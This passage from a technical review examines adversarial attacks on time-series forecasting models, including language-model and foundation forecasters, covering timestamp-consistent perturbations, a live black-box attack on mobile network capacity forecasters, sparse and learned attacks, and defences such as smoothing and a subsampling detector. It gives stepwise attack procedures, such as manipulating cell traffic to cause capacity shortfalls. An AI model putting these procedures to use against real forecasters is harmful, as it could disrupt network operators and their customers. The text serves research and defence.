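Su and colleagues used three standard datasets: ETT (measurements from electricity transformers), Electricity (consumption by many customers) and Traffic (road occupancy). They attacked four recent forecasters: FreTS (a perceptron), SegRNN (a recurrent network), TimesNet (a convolutional network) and iTransformer (a transformer). Each model takes 96 time steps as input and forecasts the next 96. They used the last fifth of each dataset as the series to attack.

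They compared their method with eight existing attacks, which compute a separate perturbation for each window. To make the perturbations consistent, they randomly picked one of the conflicting values for each timestamp. The table gives the increase in mean squared error, averaged over the models. In the transfer tests, the attacker computed the perturbation on one of the other three models.

| Dataset | Summed gradients, known model | Best adapted attack, known model | Summed gradients, transfer | Best adapted attack, transfer |
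|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 10.9% | 6.4% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Electricity | 25.7% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| Traffic | 9.5% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

iTransformer accounts for much of the large average increase in error on Electricity. Its error rose by 55.6%, while the other three models' errors rose by 14.8% to 24.2%. On Traffic, five of the adapted attacks made SegRNN's forecasts slightly more accurate.

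Random selection is a weak way to adapt the older attacks. Each attack finds changes that work together in one window, and picking values from different windows breaks up that combination. An attacker could instead use the most common sign across the overlapping windows, which is close to summing the gradients. In a test on ETT with SegRNN, the new method came close to its full effect after one round, so most of its advantage there comes from summing the gradients rather than from the longer search.

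In the same test, all the attacks weakened as the input window grew from 48 to 120 readings. A larger budget helped the summed-gradient attack more than the others.

### How much consistency costs

Su and colleagues also ran the older attacks on Traffic without requiring consistency, using TimesNet as the known model. Comparing these results with the earlier ones for the same model and dataset shows how much the consistency requirement itself weakens an attack, and how much of the weakening comes from handling the requirement badly.

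| Attack on TimesNet | Separate values in each window | One value per timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| Gradient sign method with absolute error | 103.7% | 3.2% |
| Pushing each forecast up or down | 105.3% | 1.2% |
| Summed gradients | not applicable | 15.5% |

An attacker who may rewrite every window can double the error. With random selection, almost none of that increase remains. Optimising for consistency restores some of the effect, but only to about 15% of that of the strongest unrestricted attack. A better search might close part of this gap, so the figures give an upper estimate of how much the consistency requirement weakens attacks on this model and dataset.

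The large effects of the unrestricted attacks also depended on the model. When Su and colleagues applied the perturbations from TimesNet to the other three networks, the attack that had raised TimesNet's error by 105.3% lowered their average error by 0.9%. The consistent perturbation raised it by 0.9%, a small effect but the largest increase from any method. Su and colleagues also found that consistent perturbations looked similar whichever network they used to compute them, while the older attacks produced quite different patterns for each. This is probably because summing over many positions cancels some of the directions that only one network is sensitive to.

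Even the consistent attack is impossible on a live feed, because its loss contains the true future values. The last window that includes a given reading starts with that reading, covers the next 95, and has a target that covers the 96 after those. To choose the false value when the reading arrives, the attacker would need to know the next 191 readings, or almost eight days of hourly data. The attack avoids conflicting values but still requires knowing the future values, which more than doubled the error in the small worked example.

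The comparison leaves out two simple controls, random noise and a constant offset. An attacker could use past data to choose the best offset for each variable, then apply it without knowing the current input or future values. If this offset raised the error on ETT by nearly 10.9%, the more elaborate attack would add little.

### When the past is fixed and the future unknown

An attacker on a live feed can change only the newest reading, because the model has already received the others. Limiting the attacker's memory does not by itself restrict an attack to that reading. In the attack by Tokgoz and colleagues, the attacker has only a short buffer of readings and perturbs the input at selected steps, leaving it clean at the others. If a perturbation covers the whole window at one step and disappears at the next, the readings that appear in both windows return to their original values. The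 attack is therefore consistent only if it alters nothing but the newest reading.

Their rule for choosing when to attack is also doubtful. They aim to attack when the model is confident, but the attack starts when the model's forecast interval is among the widest of the recent past, which normally means the model is uncertain. The clean error is probably larger than usual at such moments, so a fair measure of the attack's effect has to compare attacked and clean errors at the same steps.

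*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) again uses the model's own clean forecast in place of the unknown outcome. An attacker cannot tell from that forecast alone whether it is too high or too low. An independent estimate of the future can indicate the direction of the error, and a recent study of mobile networks measures how much this helps.

Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil (2026), in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, attack models that decide how much capacity an operator should reserve for a network cell. Reserving too much wastes money, while reserving too little can breach the operator's service agreements. The cost function reflects this difference. If $z$ is the forecast capacity minus the actual demand, on a scale where 1 is the peak traffic in the training data, the cost with their settings is

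$$c(z) = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.1z & \text{if } z \le 0, \\ 1 - 10z & \text{if } 0 < z \le 0.1, \\ z - 0.1 & \text{if } z > 0.1. \end{cases}$$

The best direction of attack depends on where the forecast lies relative to demand. A forecast 0.1 above demand costs nothing. At 0.12 above demand the cost is 0.02, and lowering the forecast by 0.05 increases it to 0.30, while raising the forecast by the same amount increases it only to 0.07. At 0.30 above demand, lowering the forecast reduces the cost, so the attack has to raise it.

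The attacker can query the model but doesn't know its parameters. At each step, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate the next traffic value with a separate forecasting model.
2. Ask the target model for its forecast with the current reading unchanged, raised by a fixed amount and lowered by the same amount.
3. Use the estimate to calculate the cost of each forecast.
4. Apply the change with the highest cost, or none if both would reduce it.

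The attacker raises a reading by sending extra traffic from connected devices and lowers it by disconnecting devices that normally transmit all the time. Every change stays in the record, so the attack is timestamp-consistent without any extra rule.

### What the live attacker loses

Miermont and colleagues tested the attack on traffic from 25 cells in central Milan, recorded every ten minutes, and on hourly data from 30 base stations released by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). They attacked a separate convolutional network for each cell, which takes six values as input and forecasts the next one.

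The attacker's forecasts were simulated by adding random errors to the true next value, not produced by a real forecasting model. The mean squared error was 0.025 for a good forecaster and 0.10 for a poor one. The good forecaster's typical error is about 0.16, which is larger than the perturbations of 0.05 and 0.10 in the main tests. The forecast can still be useful because the attacker only needs it to choose a direction.

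| Perturbation of 0.10 | Milan | ITU |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost without attack | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Average cost with the good estimate | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Forecasts below demand without attack | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Forecasts below demand with the good estimate | 10.5% | 4.4% |

If the attacker knew the next value exactly, the cost in Milan would rise to about 3.1 times its normal level, or roughly 0.40. That is an increase of about 0.27, compared with 0.18 for the good estimate, so not knowing the future reduces the damage by about a third. The poor estimate did less harm than the good one but more than changes in random directions.

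Real forecasting errors could be less favourable to the attacker than the simulated ones, which average zero and are unrelated to the target model's errors. Two models trained on the same traffic may miss the same sudden rise in demand, and the attacker would then tend to choose the wrong direction just when the target model's forecast is already poor.

All the attackers in the experiment, including the one with perfect knowledge, can alter only the current reading, so the experiment doesn't measure how much being unable to change past readings weakens an attack. A further test could let an attacker choose all six readings afresh for each forecast, as most earlier studies do.

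The attack changed the forecasts for the two datasets by similar amounts, averaging 20.8% for Milan and 17.2% for the ITU data. Miermont and colleagues attribute the difference in damage to the clean forecasts. More of the Milan forecasts were just above demand, so a small decrease was enough to breach the service agreement. An operator could reduce this risk by reserving a larger margin, but would pay for more unused capacity.

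False readings remain in the window for several steps after the attacker stops. They damage the first forecast most and the second noticeably, and then the effect fades. The attacker chooses each change only for its effect on the next forecast, which partly explains this decline. An attacker who planned for all the forecasts that a reading will influence, as Su and colleagues do, would have to predict traffic further ahead and would make larger errors.

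The extra traffic an attacker sends is real, which complicates the scoring, as real orders do in a share market. If the attacker sends the same extra load in the next interval, demand is higher and a higher forecast is partly correct. The study appears to compare the forecasts with the traffic that would have occurred without the attacker.

Here too, a comparison with a constant offset is missing. An attacker who always lowered the readings by 0.10 would need neither a forecast of the traffic nor any queries during the attack. This might do considerable damage, at least in Milan, because the cost function penalizes shortages so heavily. Miermont and colleagues compare their attack only with random directions, whose effects on the forecast partly cancel within the six-value window, so it is unclear how much the attacker gains by observing the traffic.

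## Sparse attacks computed for the current input

Seeing the input should help most when an attacker can change only a few entries and must choose which ones, because the entries that matter may differ from one window to the next, as in the two-regime example. Some published sparse attacks choose both the positions and the values of the changes for each window, while others fix the positions in advance and compute only the values from the current data.

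### Misleading a forecast through other series

Many models forecast several related series together, such as the electricity use of ten customers. In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) test whether an attacker can distort the forecast for one series without changing that series' own history. They suggest, for example, that someone could distort a forecast of one share price by trading other shares whose prices the model also uses.

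The attacks target DeepVAR, a recurrent network that forecasts a range of possible values with their probabilities. It receives ten series, and for electricity it uses a window of the past 96 hours to forecast the next 24. The attacker knows the model's parameters and tries to halve or double its original forecast for the last hour of one series. The attacker may alter up to $\kappa$ of the other series, changing each reading by at most half of the largest value in the window.

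The deterministic version chooses the series as follows:

1. Use projected gradient descent to compute a perturbation for all ten series, with no limit on how many change.
2. For each series other than the target, add up the absolute changes over the window.
3. Keep the changes to the $\kappa$ series with the largest totals, and return all the others, including the target, to their true values.

This shortcut avoids testing every combination of series. With nine series, there are at most 126 combinations of any size, so an exhaustive search would have been feasible and would have shown how much the shortcut weakens the attack. It probably does weaken it, because it picks values that work alongside changes that step 3 then removes. In the attack on road sensors by Liu, Liu and Jiang, computing values specifically for the altered sensors mattered more than the choice of sensors.

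The random version gives each series $i$ a probability of being altered:

$$r_i = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{d}} \sqrt{\frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_j \gamma_j}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of series and $\gamma_i$ is a positive weight that the attacker finds by gradient descent. The changes to a selected series come from a normal distribution, whose mean and spread the attacker also finds by gradient descent. The probabilities never add up to more than $\kappa$, so the number of altered series stays within the limit on average, but not in every draw. With ten series, $\kappa = 1$ and equal weights, each series has a 10% chance of being selected. The attack alters none of the nine available series in 39% of draws, exactly one in another 39%, and two or more in the rest.

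The table shows how much each attack increased the forecasting error. The Wiki data are daily Wikipedia page views, and the Traffic data are occupancy rates of car lanes in San Francisco. On Traffic, the attack targets two series at once, leaving eight others that it can alter.

| Limit on altered series ($\kappa$) | Electricity, deterministic | Electricity, random | Wiki, deterministic | Wiki, random | Traffic, deterministic | Traffic, random |
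|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 48% | 86% | −4% | 6% |
| 3 | 60% | 149% | 68% | 133% | −6% | −3% |
| 5 | 102% | 214% | 159% | 205% | 21% | 19% |
| 7 | 134% | 243% | 214% | 275% | 59% | 55% |
| 9 | 190% | 255% | 282% | 384% | 103% | 78% |

An attacker can therefore make forecasts considerably worse without altering the target series, but on Traffic this requires altering about half of the other series. The results also vary widely. On Electricity, Liu and colleagues report an error of 0.285 ± 0.168 on clean data and 0.341 ± 0.211 with one series altered.

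They conclude that the random version is more effective. It must either search better or have a looser budget, because the average effect of a random perturbation never exceeds that of the best perturbation it might draw. The random version sometimes alters more than $\kappa$ series, and the published algorithm has no step that keeps the normally distributed changes within the size limit. They also argue that a random choice is harder to detect, but don't test a detector.

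Liu and colleagues tried both to halve and to double the forecast, and reported the larger of the two errors. If they picked the larger error separately for each window, they used the true outcome to choose the direction of the attack, which a live attacker couldn't do.

A model that always forecasts zero for a series of positive values has a weighted quantile loss, the error measure used here, of exactly 1. The random attack with $\kappa = 9$ raised the Electricity error to 1.03, making the forecasts about as bad as always forecasting zero. On a fourth dataset, New York taxi rides, the model scored 1.21 before any attack, so its increases under attack are weak evidence of how a useful forecaster would respond.

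When the attacker could alter only one series to mislead the forecast for series 1, the deterministic method chose series 5. Liu and colleagues don't report how often this choice changes from window to window. If it rarely changes, an attacker could choose the series once and would need the current data only to compute the values. When they computed the attack on series 5 with a model that forecasts only that series, the error for series 1 rose from 0.288 to 0.322, compared with 0.390 when they used DeepVAR. Most of the damage therefore required knowing how the model relates the two series.

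### Two defences against indirect attacks

The first defence, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the forecasts. Liu and colleagues prove that this limits how far an attack can shift the forecast. Let $G(u)$ be the probability that the smoothed forecast is at most $u$, and $G_\delta(u)$ the same probability under a perturbation $\delta$. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$,

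$$\sup_u |G(u) - G_\delta(u)| \le \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}\, \|\delta\|_2.$$

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only for perturbations smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. In the experiments, the noise is 10% of each reading, while the attacker may change a reading by half of the largest reading. A single change of that size is at least five times the noise level, which makes the bound about 16 for ten series. Even the sharpest bound of this kind would allow a difference of 0.99, so the theorem offers no protection against the attacks in the study.

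The second defence trains the forecaster against a random sparse attack. Each training round first updates the attack to increase the forecaster's error, then updates the forecaster to predict the true outcomes from the attacked data. The defender doesn't know which series a real attacker will target or how many will change, so Liu and colleagues let the simulated attack change at most five series.

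This training worked very well on Traffic. When the deterministic attack altered all the other series, the trained model's error rose only from 0.184 to 0.197. The undefended model's error rose from 0.228 to 0.464, and smoothing reduced that only to 0.424. Results on Electricity were mixed. Against the random attack, training reduced the error from 1.03 to 0.65 with $\kappa = 9$ but increased it from 0.72 to 0.81 with $\kappa = 3$.

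Training against the simulated attack made another model, Informer, more vulnerable. Informer is a transformer that forecasts single values instead of probabilities, and its mean squared error on clean Traffic data was 0.055. Altering one other series had no visible effect, but altering all the others raised the error to 1.31 without the training and 2.18 with it. Smoothing was the better defence for this model, with an error of 0.81.

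### Language models and a tenth of the time steps

A sparse attack can also limit the number of altered time steps. In their 2025 workshop paper *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting*, Liu and Jiang alter 10% of the steps. They argue that existing attacks, which often alter the whole series, are impractical. They and their colleagues had earlier attacked large language models used for forecasting in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*.

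The targets include three kinds of forecaster. LLMTime writes a series out as digits and has a general language model, such as GPT-4, continue it. TimeLLM converts the series into a form that an unchanged language model can process. TimeGPT is a commercial model trained on time series from the start. The project's web page, *Attack LLMs in TS*, describes all the attacks in this line of work as black-box, meaning that the attacker uses only the models' answers to queries.

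Liu and Jiang choose the steps by adapting subspace pursuit, a method from signal processing. In its general form, the method keeps a set of $k$ candidate positions and revises it in rounds. Each round adds the positions expected to add the most effect, recalculates the values for the enlarged set, and then drops all but the $k$ positions with the largest values. Later rounds can therefore correct an early mistake, and the final values suit the positions that remain. The deterministic attack on DeepVAR selects positions only once and keeps the values calculated before that selection.

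Liu and Jiang report that changing a tenth of the input significantly degrades the forecasts of all these models on a range of datasets. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, later compared a sparse attack with a dense one against Google's TimesFM on hourly electricity consumption in northern Illinois. The dense attack raised the mean absolute error from 0.257 to 0.425. The sparse attack, which altered 40% of the steps, raised it to 0.403, or 87% of the dense attack's increase.

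The sparse attack made larger changes to each step it altered, so this result doesn't show that altering 40% of the steps would do nearly as much damage as altering all of them under the same size limit. If a linear forecaster gave every reading the same weight, an attacker who altered 40% of them would need changes 2.5 times as large to cause the same shift as altering them all, and one who altered 10% would need changes ten times as large. The changes don't have to be as much larger when a few readings carry most of the weight. In the four-value linear forecaster from the worked example, the best single change shifts the forecast half as much as changing all four values.

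### Foundation models and the last time steps

Foundation models for time series are trained on many datasets and can forecast a new series without further training. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* attacks six of them on eight datasets from areas such as energy, transport, weather and sales. In the main tests, each model takes 128 values as input.

To find the most sensitive positions, the researchers calculated the gradient for each window and recorded the 25 positions where it was largest. These clustered near the end of the window, just before the forecast. The attack therefore alters the last steps by default, for example the last 32 of 128 when it may alter at most 25% of them.

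This rule adapts the values to the current data but fixes the positions in advance. An attacker loses little by this if the positions are equally influential in every window. One of the models, Moirai, was also sensitive at particular positions that stayed the same across datasets, possibly because it processes readings in patches. An attacker could fix those positions in advance too.

The rule isn't timestamp-consistent, because an altered reading would have to return to its true value once it left the last 32 positions. A live attacker could therefore use the rule for a single forecast but not for every successive one.

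The study compares an attacker who can compute gradients with one who can only query the model. The first uses 300 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). The second uses SimBA, which picks a direction at random, tries adding and subtracting a small step along it, and keeps whichever change helps the attack. The table gives the increase in error as a multiple of the clean error, so 1 means the error doubled. Each range covers the eight datasets.

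| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| Chronos | not tested | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 0.52 to 2.50 |

These figures average over attacks that alter 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the steps, so they overstate what a sparse attack achieves. The researchers didn't run PGD on Chronos and TabPFN-TS because these models sort values into discrete bins, which makes ordinary gradients unusable.

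SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on all eight datasets. An attacker with gradients could have made every change that SimBA found, so TimeMoE's apparent robustness under PGD must come from a failure of the PGD search. The researchers suspect that the model's gating mechanism, which routes each input to different parts of the network, may disrupt the gradient. This resembles the gradient masking that Goldblum and colleagues suspected in their order-book LSTM.

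The perturbation budget is hard to interpret because the published rule limits each change to $\epsilon$ times the variance of the window, and variance has squared units. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a series with a standard deviation of 10 could change by 50 at each step, or five standard deviations, while a series with a standard deviation of 0.1 could change by only a twentieth of a standard deviation. Unless the code rescales the data first or uses the standard deviation instead, the results for different datasets come from attacks of very different relative sizes.

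When the attack altered half of the readings in a window, extending the window from 128 to 512 readings made the error more than seven times as large. But the longer window also let the attacker change four times as many readings, 256 instead of 64.

For targeted attacks, the attacker constructs the target from the model's own forecast. If $\hat{x}_\tau$ is the original forecast for step $\tau$, the target is

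$$y_\tau = a\,\hat{x}_\tau + c(\tau).$$

A negative $a$ flips the forecast, a positive $a$ stretches or shrinks it, and $c(\tau)$ can add a drift or shift only part of the horizon. On TimesFM, PGD removed 58% to 80% of the distance to the target when the target changed the whole forecast, and 27% to 47% when it changed only part of the horizon.

Against UniTS, attacks that targeted part of the forecast horizon left the forecast several times further from the target than it started. Leaving the data unchanged would have produced a better result, so the search failed, and the target was also difficult. Weather attacks that target a single region, such as FABLE, face a similar difficulty.

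### What gradients and queries cost

Gradient access makes attacks much more effective, even when the attacker may alter every step. In tests on TimesFM by Ma and colleagues, a query-only attack raised the mean absolute error by 0.168, while PGD, which uses gradients, raised it by 0.408 at the same perturbation scale. None of the attackers knew the future values, so those with gradient access pushed every forecast towards zero.

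Without gradients, an attacker is limited mainly by the number of queries. The foundation-model study also tried a method that estimates the gradient by changing one reading at a time, with a limit of 500 queries. If each reading takes two queries, one complete estimate for a 128-value window takes 256, so 500 queries aren't quite enough for two. This may explain why the method was the weakest of the three. Altering only the last 32 readings would allow seven complete estimates, so sparsity can save queries when the attacker already knows which readings to change.

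Queries to a commercial model also cost money. Ma and colleagues paid \$99 a month for 10,000 calls to TimeGPT, or about a cent each, so a 500-query attack would cost about \$5 per window. The provider might notice hundreds of nearly identical requests. A universal perturbation avoids both problems during the attack.

### Learning from earlier attacks

A learned attack does the search in advance but still adapts to the current data. In *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) first collect sparse attacks on a forecasting model, then train a small network to produce similar ones for new windows without querying that model again.

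The original attacks come from nVITA, which changes a chosen number of readings per window, here just one. It represents each candidate attack as a time step, a variable and an amount of change. It then evolves a population of candidates by repeatedly combining and altering them and keeping the better ones. Xiao and colleagues use a population of 15 for up to 60 rounds. If the search tests each candidate once per round, changing a single reading takes up to about 900 queries.

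Xiao and colleagues' generator is a small convolutional network with two outputs. The first is a sensitivity score for each time step, and the second is a candidate change to each step. The attack then alters only the highest-scoring step. They train the generator using attacks on 100 windows from the test data and test it on another 150 from the same data.

The learned attack lies between universal and input-specific attacks. The attacker fixes the generator's parameters in advance, as with a universal perturbation, but the generator's output depends on the current window. The best possible generator does at least as well as any fixed pattern it can produce, but no better than $M$, the limit for an attacker who sees only the window.

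In the following results, the evolutionary search can change one reading by up to 20% of the data's average range. The error measure is 1 for a model that always forecasts the average. The last column shows results for a gradient-sign attack on every reading.

| Data and network | No attack | Learned attack | Evolutionary search | Gradient attack, all readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, CNN | 0.591 | 0.705 | 0.917 | 1.298 |
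| Electricity, GRU | 0.541 | 0.620 | 0.883 | 1.134 |
| Electricity, LSTM | 0.557 | 0.659 | 0.790 | 0.986 |
| Temperature, CNN | 0.335 | 0.382 | 0.488 | 1.071 |
| Temperature, GRU | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.419 | 1.015 |
| Temperature, LSTM | 0.322 | 0.390 | 0.469 | 1.254 |

In these six cases, the learned attack achieved only 19% to 46% of the original attack's increase in error, although Xiao and colleagues call their performance similar. Multiplying the generated changes by 1.75 narrowed the gap, and the learned attack then outperformed the original on both LSTMs. However, the published method has no step that keeps the enlarged changes within the original size limit.

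The training method may explain part of the loss. The generator is trained to imitate earlier changes by minimising the squared difference from them, not to maximise the forecasting error. Suppose the evolutionary search sometimes adds 0.2 and sometimes subtracts 0.2 on similar windows, with equal success. The change that minimises the squared difference is then close to zero, which does little damage. Enlarging the generated changes partly compensates for this averaging.

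The generator also had trouble finding the right time step. On exchange-rate and oil-price data, it chose the same step as the evolutionary search in at most 20% of windows. It matched the search more often on electricity and temperature data, usually when it had 200 training examples. A useful control would be a sparse universal perturbation that always applies the same fixed change to the step the search chose most often. Without that control, we can't tell how much using the current window improved the generator's attacks.

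The learned attack took less than a second per window, compared with 3.5 to 16 seconds for the evolutionary search. Even 16 seconds is short for hourly data, so the reduction in queries matters more. But collecting 100 examples first takes about 90,000 queries at the rate above, so the attacker benefits only if they use the generator on more than 100 further windows, or if querying the model is safer before the attack than during it.

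### Detecting sparse changes

Sparse perturbations leave most readings intact, but the readings they alter may stand out more. Ma and colleagues tested this with a detector that uses the ability of foundation models to accept inputs of different lengths. The detector works as follows:

1. Split the window into several shorter series, for example by taking every fourth reading from four different starting points.
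2. Make a separate forecast from each shorter series.
3. Measure how strongly the forecasts correlate with one another.
4. Flag the input if the average correlation falls below a threshold set on clean data.

The shorter series from a clean window should produce similar forecasts. An attack designed for the full window may lose its effect, or act differently, when most of the altered readings are missing. In the main tests on three models and three energy datasets, the detector missed 0% to 8.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0% to 7.2% of clean inputs.

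When tested on TimesFM, the detector missed 1.0% of the sparse attacks, which altered 40% of the steps, and 1.9% of the attacks that altered every step. Ma and colleagues explain that each change in the sparse attack is larger, so removing some of them affects the forecasts more. This is plausible, but the percentages correspond to about one and two missed attacks among roughly 103 windows, and the sparse attack was also slightly weaker. A difference of one window is too small to show that sparse attacks are easier to detect, though the result gives no sign that they are harder.

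The detector wrongly flagged 5.8% of clean inputs in both tests. For a model that forecasts every hour, that would be about 1.4 false alarms a day. About a third of the 21 missed attacks that Ma and colleagues list didn't increase the error, but others were serious, including one that tripled it.

Ma and colleagues present the sparse attack as a test against an adversary who knows the defence, but the attack doesn't use the detector's output. In a more demanding test, the attacker would compute changes that shift the forecasts from all the shorter series in the same way. The defender can choose at random how to split the window, but Ma and colleagues keep that choice fixed afterwards, which gives an attacker time to work it out.

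A smooth perturbation might pass the detector without such effort. If an attacker adds the same amount to every reading, each shorter series carries the same offset, and their forecasts may still agree. Even if the forecasts shifted by different amounts, their correlation would stay the same. Adding a constant to only the last quarter of the window would also affect all the shorter series almost equally. Ma and colleagues don't test either case. They also don't test clean data with random noise of the same size, which would show whether the detector responds to attacks or just to rough data.
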